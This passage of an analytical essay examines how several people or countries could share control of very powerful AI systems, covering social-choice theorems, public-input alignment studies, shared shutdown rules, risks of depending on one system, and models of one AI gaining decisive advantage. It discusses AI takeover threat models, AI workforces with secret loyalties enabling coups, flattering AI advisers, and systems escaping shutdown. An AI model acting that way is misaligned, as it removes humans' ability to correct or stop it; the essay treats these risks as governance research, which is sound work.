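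The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* describes a long-standing criticism that nobody can separate the weights from the utilities. If the towns multiply all their scores by ten and the system divides their weight by ten, it makes the same choices. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone puts everyone's utilities on a common scale, and choosing that scale amounts to choosing the weights.

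Adding utilities also doesn't account for how benefits are spread. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but many people would prefer the first option. Multiplying utilities favours it, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1, but Harsanyi's assumptions exclude that method.

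The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events, but the grid's owners may not. If the city expects a hot summer and the towns expect a mild one, they can disagree about a plan even if they want the same things.

### When people have different beliefs

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) drops the assumption of shared beliefs. He considers two parties, such as two countries, that agree on a policy for a machine before it starts work. They look for a *Pareto-optimal* policy, which means that, judged by each party's own beliefs, no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

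The argument has three steps:

1. Any such policy maximises *w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂] for some pair of weights, where E₁ and E₂ are the two parties' own expectations.
2. Each party's expectation is an average over everything the machine might observe. An observation *o* contributes P₁(*o*)E₁[*U*₁ | *o*] to the first party's expectation, where P₁(*o*) is the probability that this party gave to *o*.
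3. Once the machine has observed *o*, it should therefore choose the action that maximises *w*₁P₁(*o*)E₁[*U*₁ | *o*] + *w*₂P₂(*o*)E₂[*U*₂ | *o*].

The machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what happened. A party whose predictions come true gains influence over everything the machine does later. If the parties share the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

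Suppose a city and a town share a reserve of electricity that is worth 1 to whoever gets all of it and 0.5 to whoever gets half. The city is 90% sure that the summer will be hot, and the town is 90% sure that it will be mild. An equal split gives each of them 0.5. If instead the city gets the whole reserve after a hot summer and the town gets it after a mild one, each expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so both prefer this bet to the split. The machine starts by giving them equal weights, then multiplies each weight by the probability that party gave to the actual weather. After a hot summer, the city's weight is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the town's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The city now has 90% of the total weight, and the machine gives it the reserve.

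A machine that gives each person's preferences a fixed weight can't reliably serve people who disagree. In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show a red tint on the cake, while Bob is 90% sure that they will show a green one. If they bet the cake on the colour, each expects a value of 27. A robot that gives Alice a fixed weight between one third and two thirds always splits the cake, so each gets 20. With a weight outside that range, it gives the same person the whole cake whatever the colour.

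Small differences in belief can also add up. If the city gives a 60% probability to each of ten events that then occur, and the town gives each 40%, the city's weight grows about 58-fold relative to the town's (1.5¹⁰). If they began with equal weight, the city ends up with 98% of the total and the town with 2%.

This result is hard to accept as a rule for governing anything important. Alice and Bob both like the bet only because they disagree about the facts, so at least one of them is mistaken. Their combined score is 30 points under the bet, whatever the colour, and 40 under the split. Predicting well also doesn't make someone's needs more important, since a patient on a ventilator needs electricity just as much after misjudging the weather.

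The losing side will want to back out, too. A town whose weight has fallen to 2% has a strong reason to leave the arrangement and build its own system. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, so the parties may never make the bet if they foresee how it could end.

Critch lists other gaps. Pareto optimality excludes wasteful policies, but it allows unfair ones, such as a policy that serves one party and ignores the other. Each party also compares the deal with what it could get alone, and may exaggerate the value of that alternative to get a larger weight. Finally, the theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but real parties might learn something by talking.

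Critch and Krueger hope AI systems could help with talks between people who disagree. They cite Robert Aumann's theorem that two rational people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly continue to disagree. Scott Aaronson showed that such people can bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging about 1/ε² bits of information. To get within ten percentage points, they would need roughly 100 yes-or-no answers. However, people in a political dispute rarely start from the same assumptions.

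### What the voting theorems rule out

If nobody can put people's utilities on a common scale, the system could ask them only to rank the options. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about methods that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. With three or more options, no method can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking for every possible set of individual rankings.
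- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Suppose that in a shortage the city would protect homes first, then factories, then farms. The company would protect factories, then farms, then homes, and a town would protect farms, then homes, then factories. Two of the three put homes above factories, two put factories above farms, and two put farms above homes. So whichever the system protects first, a majority would prefer that it protect something else first.

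Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved a second theorem, that when three or more options can win, any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for lying. Suppose three owners rank four plans, and a plan gets 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for a last. Two owners put plan A first and plan B second, while the third owner puts B first and A second. Plan A wins 8 points to 7. But if the third owner falsely ranks A last, B wins 7 to 6.

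Neither theorem shows that one system can't serve many people. Majority voting between two options avoids both. So does majority voting on an amount, such as how much power to hold in reserve, if each owner prefers amounts closer to their own ideal. The middle owner's ideal then beats every other amount, and nobody gains by lying. Letting a randomly chosen voter decide also gives nobody a reason to lie. Asking how strongly people feel avoids Arrow's theorem, but it again requires a common scale and gives people a reason to exaggerate. Every democracy works within these limits, and an AI system could too, but its designers have to choose which condition to give up.

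Developers of language models already make this choice, often without calling it a choice. In a common training method, people compare pairs of answers, a program learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the model learns to write answers that score well. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, the scores rank answers by how often a random person prefers each one to a random alternative. This is the Borda count, the points system that the third owner cheated. It favours answers that few people object to over answers that divide opinion.

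The method breaks Arrow's third condition. Suppose 55 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B and the other 45 prefer B, so A wins. Then someone adds answer C, a clumsier version of B. Everyone ranks C below B, but B's 45 supporters still rank it above A. A beats a random alternative 55% of the time, while B does so 72.5% of the time (the average of 45% and 100%). B now has the higher score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A model can write any number of near-copies of an answer, so the outcome may depend on which answers it happened to write most often.

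Halpern and colleagues also describe possible remedies. One comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split into two passionate halves, but two comparisons per person can, under mild conditions. When majority preferences form a cycle, as with homes, factories and farms, the system can choose at random, giving each option a one-third chance. That suits a chatbot that answers a question a million times, but it is less suitable for a one-time decision that can't be undone, because the losers have to live with the result of a single draw.

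The same difference affects research on *pluralistic alignment*, which tries to make AI systems reflect the variety of human values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists three versions: a model may present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or match the spread of opinion in a population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that one broadly acceptable answer doesn't represent that range. But a system that runs a power grid has to act, and it can't carry out several different blackout plans at once.

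### Asking the public

Designers who know how they want to combine people's views still have to collect them. An early experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), trained a model on principles that members of the public had proposed and voted on. The model showed less bias than a comparison model on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and mathematics.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. The participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the answers using the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the survey suggested and rejected or postponed others after an internal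 review. The participants could all read English, and OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with them.

The participants also wrote down what they wanted from an answer, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 15,000 of these criteria. Many conflicted. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary, and another was to include Islamic context. Scores based on the criteria predicted which of two answers an individual would prefer only a little over 60% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. They matched the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time. A system may therefore follow average opinion fairly well and still often disappoint individuals. When Hitzig and colleagues reduced each list of criteria to about four compatible ones, the shorter list often reflected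 the group's dominant views.

People's opinions also change. OpenAI reports that many of the teams it funded to study public input found that public views changed often, even from day to day. A powerful system that acted on one week's opinion could do something irreversible that people reject the next week.

People could take part in discussions more often if AI agents represented them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people try three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. They joined a discussion with AI agents, sent an agent to speak for them, or told their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most people preferred to speak for themselves, and they liked the single AI least. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and speaking for themselves, and 82% of the gap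 in perceived fairness.

But the agents did not give everyone an equal voice. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less had more influence on the final budget. Agents that spoke later or ran Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, and those running Mistral Large had the least. People who can afford a better model, or who know how to instruct it, could therefore gain influence that nobody meant to give them.

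Some participants may also act in bad faith. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a committee that repeatedly drafts, tests and revises an AI system's principles. The principles remained stable when well-intentioned people held 75% of the committee's seats, even if half of all citizens were malevolent. Reaching that share would require keeping many malevolent citizens off the committee, and whoever screened the candidates would decide whose instructions count.

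So far, these methods have had little effect on who makes the decisions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that major developers have explored ways of making alignment more democratic but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them. The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes much further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), proposing a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

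### Do people need to agree on everything?

People can share an AI system without settling most of their disagreements if its job is narrow enough that those disagreements don't affect it. Critch and Krueger point out that people disagree about what a good AI system would do for humanity, but almost everyone agrees that it should not make the world uninhabitable. They describe "existential safety systems", which would exist mainly to protect the public from catastrophes. Such a system might watch for factories that could make a very destructive technology, warn of approaching conflicts, or order dangerous machines to shut down.

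Sharing control could even make such a system more cautious. Two groups might each gamble with everyone's survival to advance different political causes. If they govern the system together, each can object to the other's gamble, and both have an interest in survival.

This is the best reply to the worry that one system can't serve everyone. It also fits the strongest reason for building a very powerful system, which is to protect against other catastrophes. But people who share a goal can still disagree about how much to give up for it. Suppose a ban on some technology would halve a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe but cost 3% of the world's income. Everyone wants to survive, but a poor country that needs the technology may judge the ban very differently from a rich one that doesn't.

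Broad statements can hide such conflicts. Anthis and colleagues first had agents draft general policies on controlling swarms of AI agents, and in all 1,000 simulated discussions the agents agreed at the earliest possible moment. Lasting disagreement appeared only when the researchers made them divide a fixed budget. The grid's owners may all tell their system to prevent a total collapse, but in a shortage it can do so only by cutting somebody off. They would have to agree in advance on a rule for who loses power, such as rotating the blackouts.

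A system with a narrow job can still be powerful. One that can monitor factories worldwide and shut down other machines could do great harm in the wrong hands. Critch and Krueger therefore expect strong pressure to give many countries a share in governing it, and if the countries can't agree on the terms, perhaps nobody will build it.

### Who can stop the system?

People who don't fully trust one another may still share a system if each has some control over whether it runs. Critch and Krueger call this *shareable execution control*. In its simplest form, the system starts only after several people enter their passwords. Cryptography can also let several parties run a computation that none of them controls alone. Parties that don't trust cryptography could divide the trained system into parts and each keep one. Two rival laboratories might exchange controls, so that each has some say over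 how the other uses a dangerous technology.

Starting a system and stopping one call for different rules. Suppose 20 stakeholders oversee a system. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly trying to stop it in a given year and a 90% chance of recognising a real danger. If their judgements are independent, the results are:

| Who can stop the system | Chance of a needless stop in a year | Chance of stopping a dangerous system |
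|---|---|---|
| Any one stakeholder | 64% | Nearly 100% |
| Any five together | 0.3% | Nearly 100% |
| Only all 20 together | Nearly 0% | 12% |

As with panels of AI checkers, an intermediate rule works better than either extreme, but it leaves a minority unprotected. If the system threatens only three of the 20, those three can't stop it, and they may be the only ones who notice the threat.

The right to stop a system is also a form of power. If a city depends on the system for electricity, anyone who can switch it off can demand something in return for leaving it on. A stakeholder whose influence has shrunk because its predictions failed would be especially tempted to do this. Critch and Krueger would give shutdown controls only to very trustworthy institutions and make the controls revocable. They also see this problem as a reason not to build systems whose sudden shutdown would cause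 widespread harm.

None of these rules would work on a prepotent system, which by definition people can't stop. An off switch would protect people only as long as the system obeyed it. The stakeholders would therefore have to settle their main disagreements, and agree on how the system should handle unforeseen ones, before switching it on.

### Would several systems remove the disagreement?

Giving each group its own AI system makes each system's job clearer. If a city and a town have separate systems, neither system has to weigh the city's interests against the town's. This solves the problem for matters that affect only one group. There is also some evidence that variety helps people find a system that suits them. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) compared the survey answers of demographic groups with those of language models and found that the match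 improved, on average, as the number of models grew, though some groups remained harder to match than others.

Separate systems still have to settle disagreements over anything the groups share. The city and the town depend on the same power line, so their systems have to bargain over it. If they reach a deal that neither side could improve on without the other losing, the first step of Critch's argument applies to them too, and the deal maximises some weighted sum of what the two sides want. The weights depend on what each side could get without a deal. In the earlier case of a fight over $100 that costs each side $20, a side with an even chance of winning won't accept less than $30, while one with an 80% chance won't accept less than $60.

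A shared system at least lets people openly discuss and record how much weight each group's interests get, whereas bargaining among separate systems tends to favor the stronger side. The bargaining can also go badly. In simulations by Paliskara and colleagues, one shared agent handled competing requests better than separate agents did. But if a few people take control of the shared system, a group with its own system can fall back on it.

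Critch and Krueger advise people who can't agree on how to share one system to build none, but that may not happen. Critch expects that parties whose negotiations fail will get separate systems and compete, which for countries could mean an arms race. To avoid this, they would instead have to agree not to build such systems at all. That agreement might be easier to design, because it needs no weights and the only choice is whether to build, but each party would still have to trust the others to keep it.

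## What are the dangers of depending on one AI system?

If people agree to share one very powerful AI system, or if one group builds it before anyone can object, everyone comes to depend on it. The system may have a flaw that nobody can correct, or it may work exactly as its controllers wish and give them power over everyone else.

### Getting it right the first time

An AI system that takes charge of everything has to be right from the start, because nothing else is strong enough to correct it afterwards. But people rarely get a new technology right at the first attempt. In 2015, hardly anyone who studied AI safety expected the leading systems to be language models, and nobody could have explained how to make GPT-4 behave well. Developers found today's imperfect methods mostly by trial and error with weaker models. With many AI systems, people can keep learning this way. If one system turns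 out badly, they can stop using it, correct the next one and compare the two.

How much it helps to have several AI systems depends on what one flawed system can do. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, and the flaws are independent. Relying on one system then carries a 10% risk. With ten equally strong systems, there is a 65% chance that at least one is flawed, but only about a 0.015% chance that most are. Ten systems are far safer than one if a sound majority can contain the rest, but far more dangerous if a single flawed system can kill everyone before the others react. Models also often share flaws, in which case ten systems protect people less than these figures suggest.

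The chance to try again depends at least as much on whether people can reverse a deployment as on how many systems they deploy. A developer can keep replacing a single system with better versions for as long as people can still switch it off. A group of systems that people can't stop has to be right the first time, just as a single one would, unless some of its members can and will correct the others.

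### When everything runs through one system

Suppose ten cities rely on AI to run their power grids, and each AI system has a 10% chance per year of a fault that blacks out every city it serves. If each city has its own system and the faults are independent, an average of one city a year loses power. Cities that still have power can usually send engineers and generators, or even a copy of a working system. If all ten cities share one system, the average is still one city a year, but there is a 10% chance each year that all ten lose power together. Nobody nearby can help then, so the same average number of blackouts does much more harm.

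A single decision, like a single fault, can cut off everyone who depends on an AI system. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and forced the company to disable both models for every customer. The legal scholar Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that Anthropic had no way to separate its users by nationality. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the misuse that worried the government.

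Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks, although it had not malfunctioned. Customers could use Anthropic's other models or those of its competitors during that time, but a city whose grid could run only on Fable 5 would have had to manage without it.

### Keeping a way back

People can reduce these dangers by deploying a system in stages. A city might let its AI system run the power grid in one district first, keep the old controls ready, and add districts only if all goes well. Suppose the system has a flaw that blacks out each district about once every 1,000 days. A 100-day trial in one district has only a 10% chance of revealing the flaw, while the same trial in ten districts has a 63% chance. With all 100 districts connected, the flaw would cause a blackout somewhere in the city about every ten days. Deploying in stages lets engineers find most flaws of this kind while the damage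 is small.

Deploying a system in stages helps less with a flaw that appears only when the system has full control. A system that runs one district can gain little by misbehaving, and people can overrule it. However many stages there are, people may eventually become unable to take back control, and no earlier trial will have had quite the same conditions. The surest protection is to keep the system weak enough to stop, which means giving up whatever only an unstoppable system could do.

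A city can also keep a fallback that works without AI, which Perez calls for because attempts to stop an AI system will sometimes fail. Power grid operators, for example, could regularly practise running the grid by hand. If they did so one day a month, the city would lose about 3% of the benefit of automation.

Manual operation can become an inadequate fallback even if the operators keep their skills. Suppose they can supply 1,000 megawatts by hand, which is all the city needs when the AI system takes over. The system runs the lines more efficiently, so new factories open and demand grows to 1,600 megawatts. The operators can now meet only 63% of demand. The city would have to decide in advance who gets power first if the system fails, or limit how far its needs grow beyond what people can supply.

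### Power over other people

Even a flawless AI system could be dangerous to everyone who doesn't control it. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. An AI system that does all these jobs and obeys a small group removes that check on power.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, describes three ways such systems could make a coup easier. Leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that others would struggle to detect. A few people could gain exclusive access to the capabilities needed for a coup. Partly for these reasons, Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

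The number of developers also affects how concentrated power becomes. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines proposals to merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work that people can. It considers how a merger would affect security, the concentration of power and races to build AGI.

The race between Western companies may lead them to neglect safety, and a merger would end that race. But regulation could also slow it, and competition has some benefits for safety, since companies scrutinise one another's systems and try to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect of a merger on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling computers might give the United States a longer lead and therefore more time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own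 projects, and slowing down might be politically hard for a project founded to beat China.

It is also unclear how merging AI projects into one would affect security. A single project would have fewer security systems for thieves to break into, and the government would probably help protect it. But it would also be a more valuable target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep AI models away from weaker groups than to stop China from stealing them.

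Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have no rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else, and it would probably work more closely with the government. A charter could require it to sell access and stay out of politics, but the project might ignore the charter once it was powerful enough. Competing companies would find it harder to stop selling good products, because they need the sales to survive.

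Mainly because of this danger, Forethought's best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad". It calls the question very uncertain, though, and says it could be wrong for several reasons. For example, a single project might be the only way to get enough security, or regulation might fail to restrain competing companies. The judgement also depends on how likely AI systems are to take power from everyone. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, but acknowledges that many people put it higher. Someone who puts it higher and thinks a merger would leave more time for safety work could reasonably prefer one project. Forethought considers the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement more important than the choice between them.

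### One project is not one system

Forethought's analysis counts projects, while the legibility argument counts AI systems. One project can run thousands of operationally separated systems, and many owners can share one. Each combination has different dangers:

| | One system | Several systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One project in control** | A flaw can affect everything, and a few people hold the power. | People may be able to contain a flaw, but a few people still hold the power. |
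| **Several owners in control** | A flaw can affect everything, but the owners can restrain one another. | People may be able to contain a flaw, and the owners can restrain one another. The systems may fight, or become too hard to oversee. |

The one-attempt problem comes mainly from having one system, while the concentration of power comes mainly from having one project. A government that worries about a coup gains little by splitting its system into ten, because all ten would obey the same people. Sharing one system among ten countries makes a coup harder but doesn't remove a flaw in the system.

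Most large AI companies today belong in the top right cell. But many of their systems are copies of one model, so they are closer to the top left cell than you would expect from the number of systems they run.

### Why varied values might matter

Sharing power may also lead to a better future in the very long run. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how many people should hold power after AI has transformed the world, if the aim is the best possible future. In its main model, most powerholders want a good life close to home and care little about distant galaxies. A rare few, whom Forethought calls "bodhisattvas", would use those galaxies for what is truly most valuable. Equally rare rivals would use them for something incompatible with that. The two groups divide the galaxies in proportion to their numbers.

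Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A single ruler is very unlikely to be either, so the future achieves only 0.01% of its possible value on average. With 100 powerholders the average is about 1%, and with 10,000 it is about 43%. The average cannot exceed 50%, because the rivals get half.

Having more powerholders also raises the chance that one of them is extremely destructive. If one person in a million would destroy everything and could do it alone, 10,000 powerholders would still achieve about 43% on average, but a million would achieve only about 18%. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could destroy everything alone.

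Larger groups can also pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose people value money spent on a shared project a thousandth as much as money spent on their own plans. No one would fund the project alone, but if more than 1,000 people agree to contribute, each gets more from the total than they gave up. People who disagree can also improve one another's values through argument, whereas a sole ruler may hear only from flatterers. Forethought expects that going from one powerholder to between ten and 100 would bring most of the benefit of such arguments.

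Combining these effects, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, and probably higher if other objections to concentrated power are included. These figures are very rough. Forethought estimates that bodhisattvas could be as common as one person in four or as rare as one in a million. The model also assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, but 100 officers who seized power together would probably be much more alike. The conclusion that one ruler is worse than many depends less on these guesses than the exact number does. This conclusion is about people, not AI systems, so 10,000 people with different values could in principle share one system.

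### The case for concentrated control

Some people think putting one person or a small group in control of very powerful AI would be the lesser evil. They argue that most people wish others well, and that rulers have caused suffering mainly through greed, ignorance and fear of rivals. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have little to fear and no need for anyone's labour. Such a ruler could make everyone rich at almost no cost and could always get honest advice. Over decades of safety, the ruler might even become a better person.

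Spreading powerful AI widely may also be worse than depending on one system. If many people have AI that can invent weapons, the world is safe only if there is a good defence against every weapon. Suppose there are 20 possible kinds of weapon, and each independently has a 90% chance of being easier to defend against than to use. The chance that this is true of all 20 is about 12%. Governments could watch everyone to prevent attacks, but whoever did the watching would hold the concentrated power that people had wanted to avoid.

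The second argument is stronger, but it doesn't require a sole ruler. Companies already sell many people access to powerful models while blocking dangerous uses, and several owners could manage these restrictions together. Defences may also improve as weapons do, because defenders have AI too.

The first argument relies on a kind of ruler who has never existed, so we can't use history to settle it, though the historical evidence is discouraging. Leopold II of Belgium, for example, treated Belgians well while his regime brutalised the people of the Congo, who had no power over him. A ruler may also prefer a flattering AI to an honest one, or impose a cruel ideology they sincerely believe in. Nobody else could then correct the mistake, so the ruler's character would also have to be right the first time.

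A small group reduces this risk. If 2% of possible rulers are cruel, a sole ruler has a 2% chance of being cruel, but the chance that most of five independently chosen rulers are cruel is less than 0.01%. People who seize power together don't choose one another independently, so the real figure would be higher.

### Dividing authority over one system

People could also divide control of a single AI system, as constitutions divide control of a state. One body might decide its instructions, another might audit it, and others might have the power to shut it down.

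*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that the powers to build, check and stop AI systems are already in different hands, but that nothing connects them. Independent evaluators, for instance, can examine a system and warn about it, but they can't stop it. Separation of powers also requires each body to have some way to make the others act. Someone also has to be able to block an irreversible decision beforehand.

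Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes one possible arrangement, in which nine countries would found the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block them.

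The data centres would have off switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. The project would also encrypt the AI model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt it without the consent of six of them. This would make it hard for one country to take the model and run it elsewhere. It would protect less well against a country that seized data centres where the model was already running, which is what the off switches are for.

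Giving every founder a switch would also make needless halts more likely, so the project would need a fallback for whatever depended on it.

Forethought tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, although its earlier analysis leaned against a single Western project. The main difference is that no single country would control the result of an international project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says the first project to develop AGI could become a world government, and so recommends that its founding rules be temporary. Under the proposed treaty, the rules would expire five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever came first. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly suggests that AI systems should lose their authority to make decisions unless people regularly renew it.

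Formally dividing authority doesn't always divide it in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that reviewers need enough information, skill and time to judge a decision, and must actually be able to refuse it. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) found that adding an AI agent may just give one more agent the same power, and that official permissions don't always show who can act alone.

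People may also fail to use the powers they have, sometimes because nobody feels responsible for using a power that everyone shares. Perez describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, but none pressed the stop button, and he died ten days later.

Often nobody has the power to stop an AI system. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked legal authority when the harm was economic or social, and technical means when the harm was physical or the system was an agent. Only seven of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined contained binding rules about stopping AI. The European Union's AI Act requires a "stop" button for high-risk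 systems, but doesn't give any public authority the power to press it.

The American government had no law designed for stopping AI systems, so it used an export-control order against Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the two weeks before access returned were spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A shared system would need rules for both stopping and restarting it, or whoever stopped it could set the terms for restarting it.

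Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the name of the person responsible for each important decision and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop the AI system. A city could test this power at little cost by having its auditors order a surprise shutdown of the grid's AI system once a year and measure how long it takes.

Dividing authority over one AI system does more to prevent abuse of power than to prevent errors. Ten countries can all approve a system with a flaw that none of them has noticed, and if it escapes their control, they can no longer stop it by voting or by switching it off. Good auditors make this less likely, but they would probably need AI to examine a system far more capable than they are. They couldn't rely on a flawed system to audit itself, so they would need a second one from a different developer, and people would then depend on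 more than one system.

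## Can humanity choose how many powerful AI systems there are?

Even if people agreed on the best number of very powerful AI systems, they would still have to keep to it. Critch and Krueger give reasons to think that a single system would not stay single for long. According to their *multiplicity thesis*, soon after somebody learns to delegate effectively to one powerful system, other people will probably have reasons to share control of it or to build their own. They describe four ways this could happen:

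- *Outsiders seek a share of control.* If one city's grid system can affect electricity prices across a whole region, the neighbours will want a say in its instructions.
- *The creators fall out.* Partners who never settled what the system was for may split into factions once it works.
- *The owners sell copies.* An extra copy costs little to make, and buyers will pay well for it.
- *Rivals replicate the system.* Other developers can see that the goal is achievable, and they have money and reputation to gain by reaching it.

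Sales and imitation increase the number of systems, while outsiders and quarrels increase the number of people with a say. Quarrels can also lead to more systems, because a faction that leaves may take a copy with it.

The thesis is about incentives, which people sometimes resist. For example, only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than 80 years after the first one was built, though many more have had the skill to build them. But a nuclear weapon requires scarce materials and large factories, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them like any other file.

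### Could people coordinate afterwards?

Critch and Krueger set out an optimistic and a pessimistic view of what happens once several groups can build powerful systems. An optimist expects governments and other institutions to use treaties, laws and diplomacy to ensure either that nobody builds a prepotent system or that any such system is safe. The Montreal Protocol, which came only 14 years after the discovery of ozone damage, supports this view.

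A pessimist expects technology to change faster than people can adapt. In the First World War, for example, commanders had not adapted their tactics to weapons such as the machine gun, and armies suffered unprecedented casualties. Critch and Krueger also imagine that ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster, and so can do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Science and diplomacy might speed up enormously, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power.

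They don't predict which view will prove right. As a precaution, they recommend working out how multiple people could delegate to multiple systems before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answer. The drawback for supporters of a single system is that methods for managing several systems also remove a reason not to build them.

### When would one system dominate?

People would have no choice if the first very powerful AI system could prevent all others. The result would be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, including taxation.

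A singleton doesn't have to be an AI system, however. A democratic world government would qualify, and a moral code that nearly everyone followed and enforced might too. If a world government licensed a thousand AI systems and could shut down any of them, there would be one singleton and a thousand systems. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, but that doesn't imply any particular number of AI systems.

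A *decisive strategic advantage*, another of Bostrom's terms, is a lead in technology or other resources large enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this may require much more than the ability to destroy an enemy. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers of Bostrom's book disagreed about whether the United States had such an advantage in 1945, when it alone had nuclear weapons. One thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

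A small project would have to become enormously more productive to dominate the world by outproducing everyone else. If a project with a $1 billion budget became 10,000 times as productive, its output would be worth about $10 trillion, less than a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that AI would give someone a decisive advantage only if it improved very fast, especially if this surprised most of the world.

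Millidge argues that one system can dominate by improving itself only if the time it takes to double its capability is much shorter than the time by which it leads its rivals.

Suppose the leader is three months (13 weeks) ahead of its nearest rival and everyone improves at the same rate. If capability doubles every two weeks, the leader is 6.5 doublings ahead, or about 90 times as capable as that rival (2^6.5). If capability doubles every six months, the same lead is half a doubling, and the leader is about 1.4 times as capable (2^0.5).

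A leader that is 1.4 times as capable as each of its rivals might defeat any one of them but lose to two that joined forces. Millidge compares this to multiplayer strategy games, in which weaker players form alliances against whoever is ahead. A leader with a 90-fold advantage might defeat dozens of allied rivals, although the rivals' capabilities may not simply add together.

The leader also needs time to turn its capability into power. Millidge thinks a cyberattack on rival laboratories would be among the fastest methods, while winning political influence or buying up the world's computers would probably take too long.

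Millidge estimates that training a new model takes three to six months, so doubling every two weeks looks unlikely as long as each improvement requires a new model. A three-month lead would then allow at most one round of improvement. But AI systems might improve the software around a model, or learn new skills as they work, much faster than developers can train a replacement.

A lead is worth more if progress accelerates. In one of Bostrom's examples, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, then only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12, three months before its nearest rival reaches the self-improvement stage.

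### Attack, defence and delay

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have modelled how such a contest might end. They use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether one system or several would survive. In their simplest model, the first power-seeking system tries to disable the second permanently before the second can protect itself.

Let *A* be the time an attack takes to prepare and carry out, *D* the time a defence takes, and *L* the time by which the second system lags behind the first. The first system can strike after time *A*, and the second is safe after time *L* + *D*. One system therefore dominates if

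*A* < *L* + *D*.

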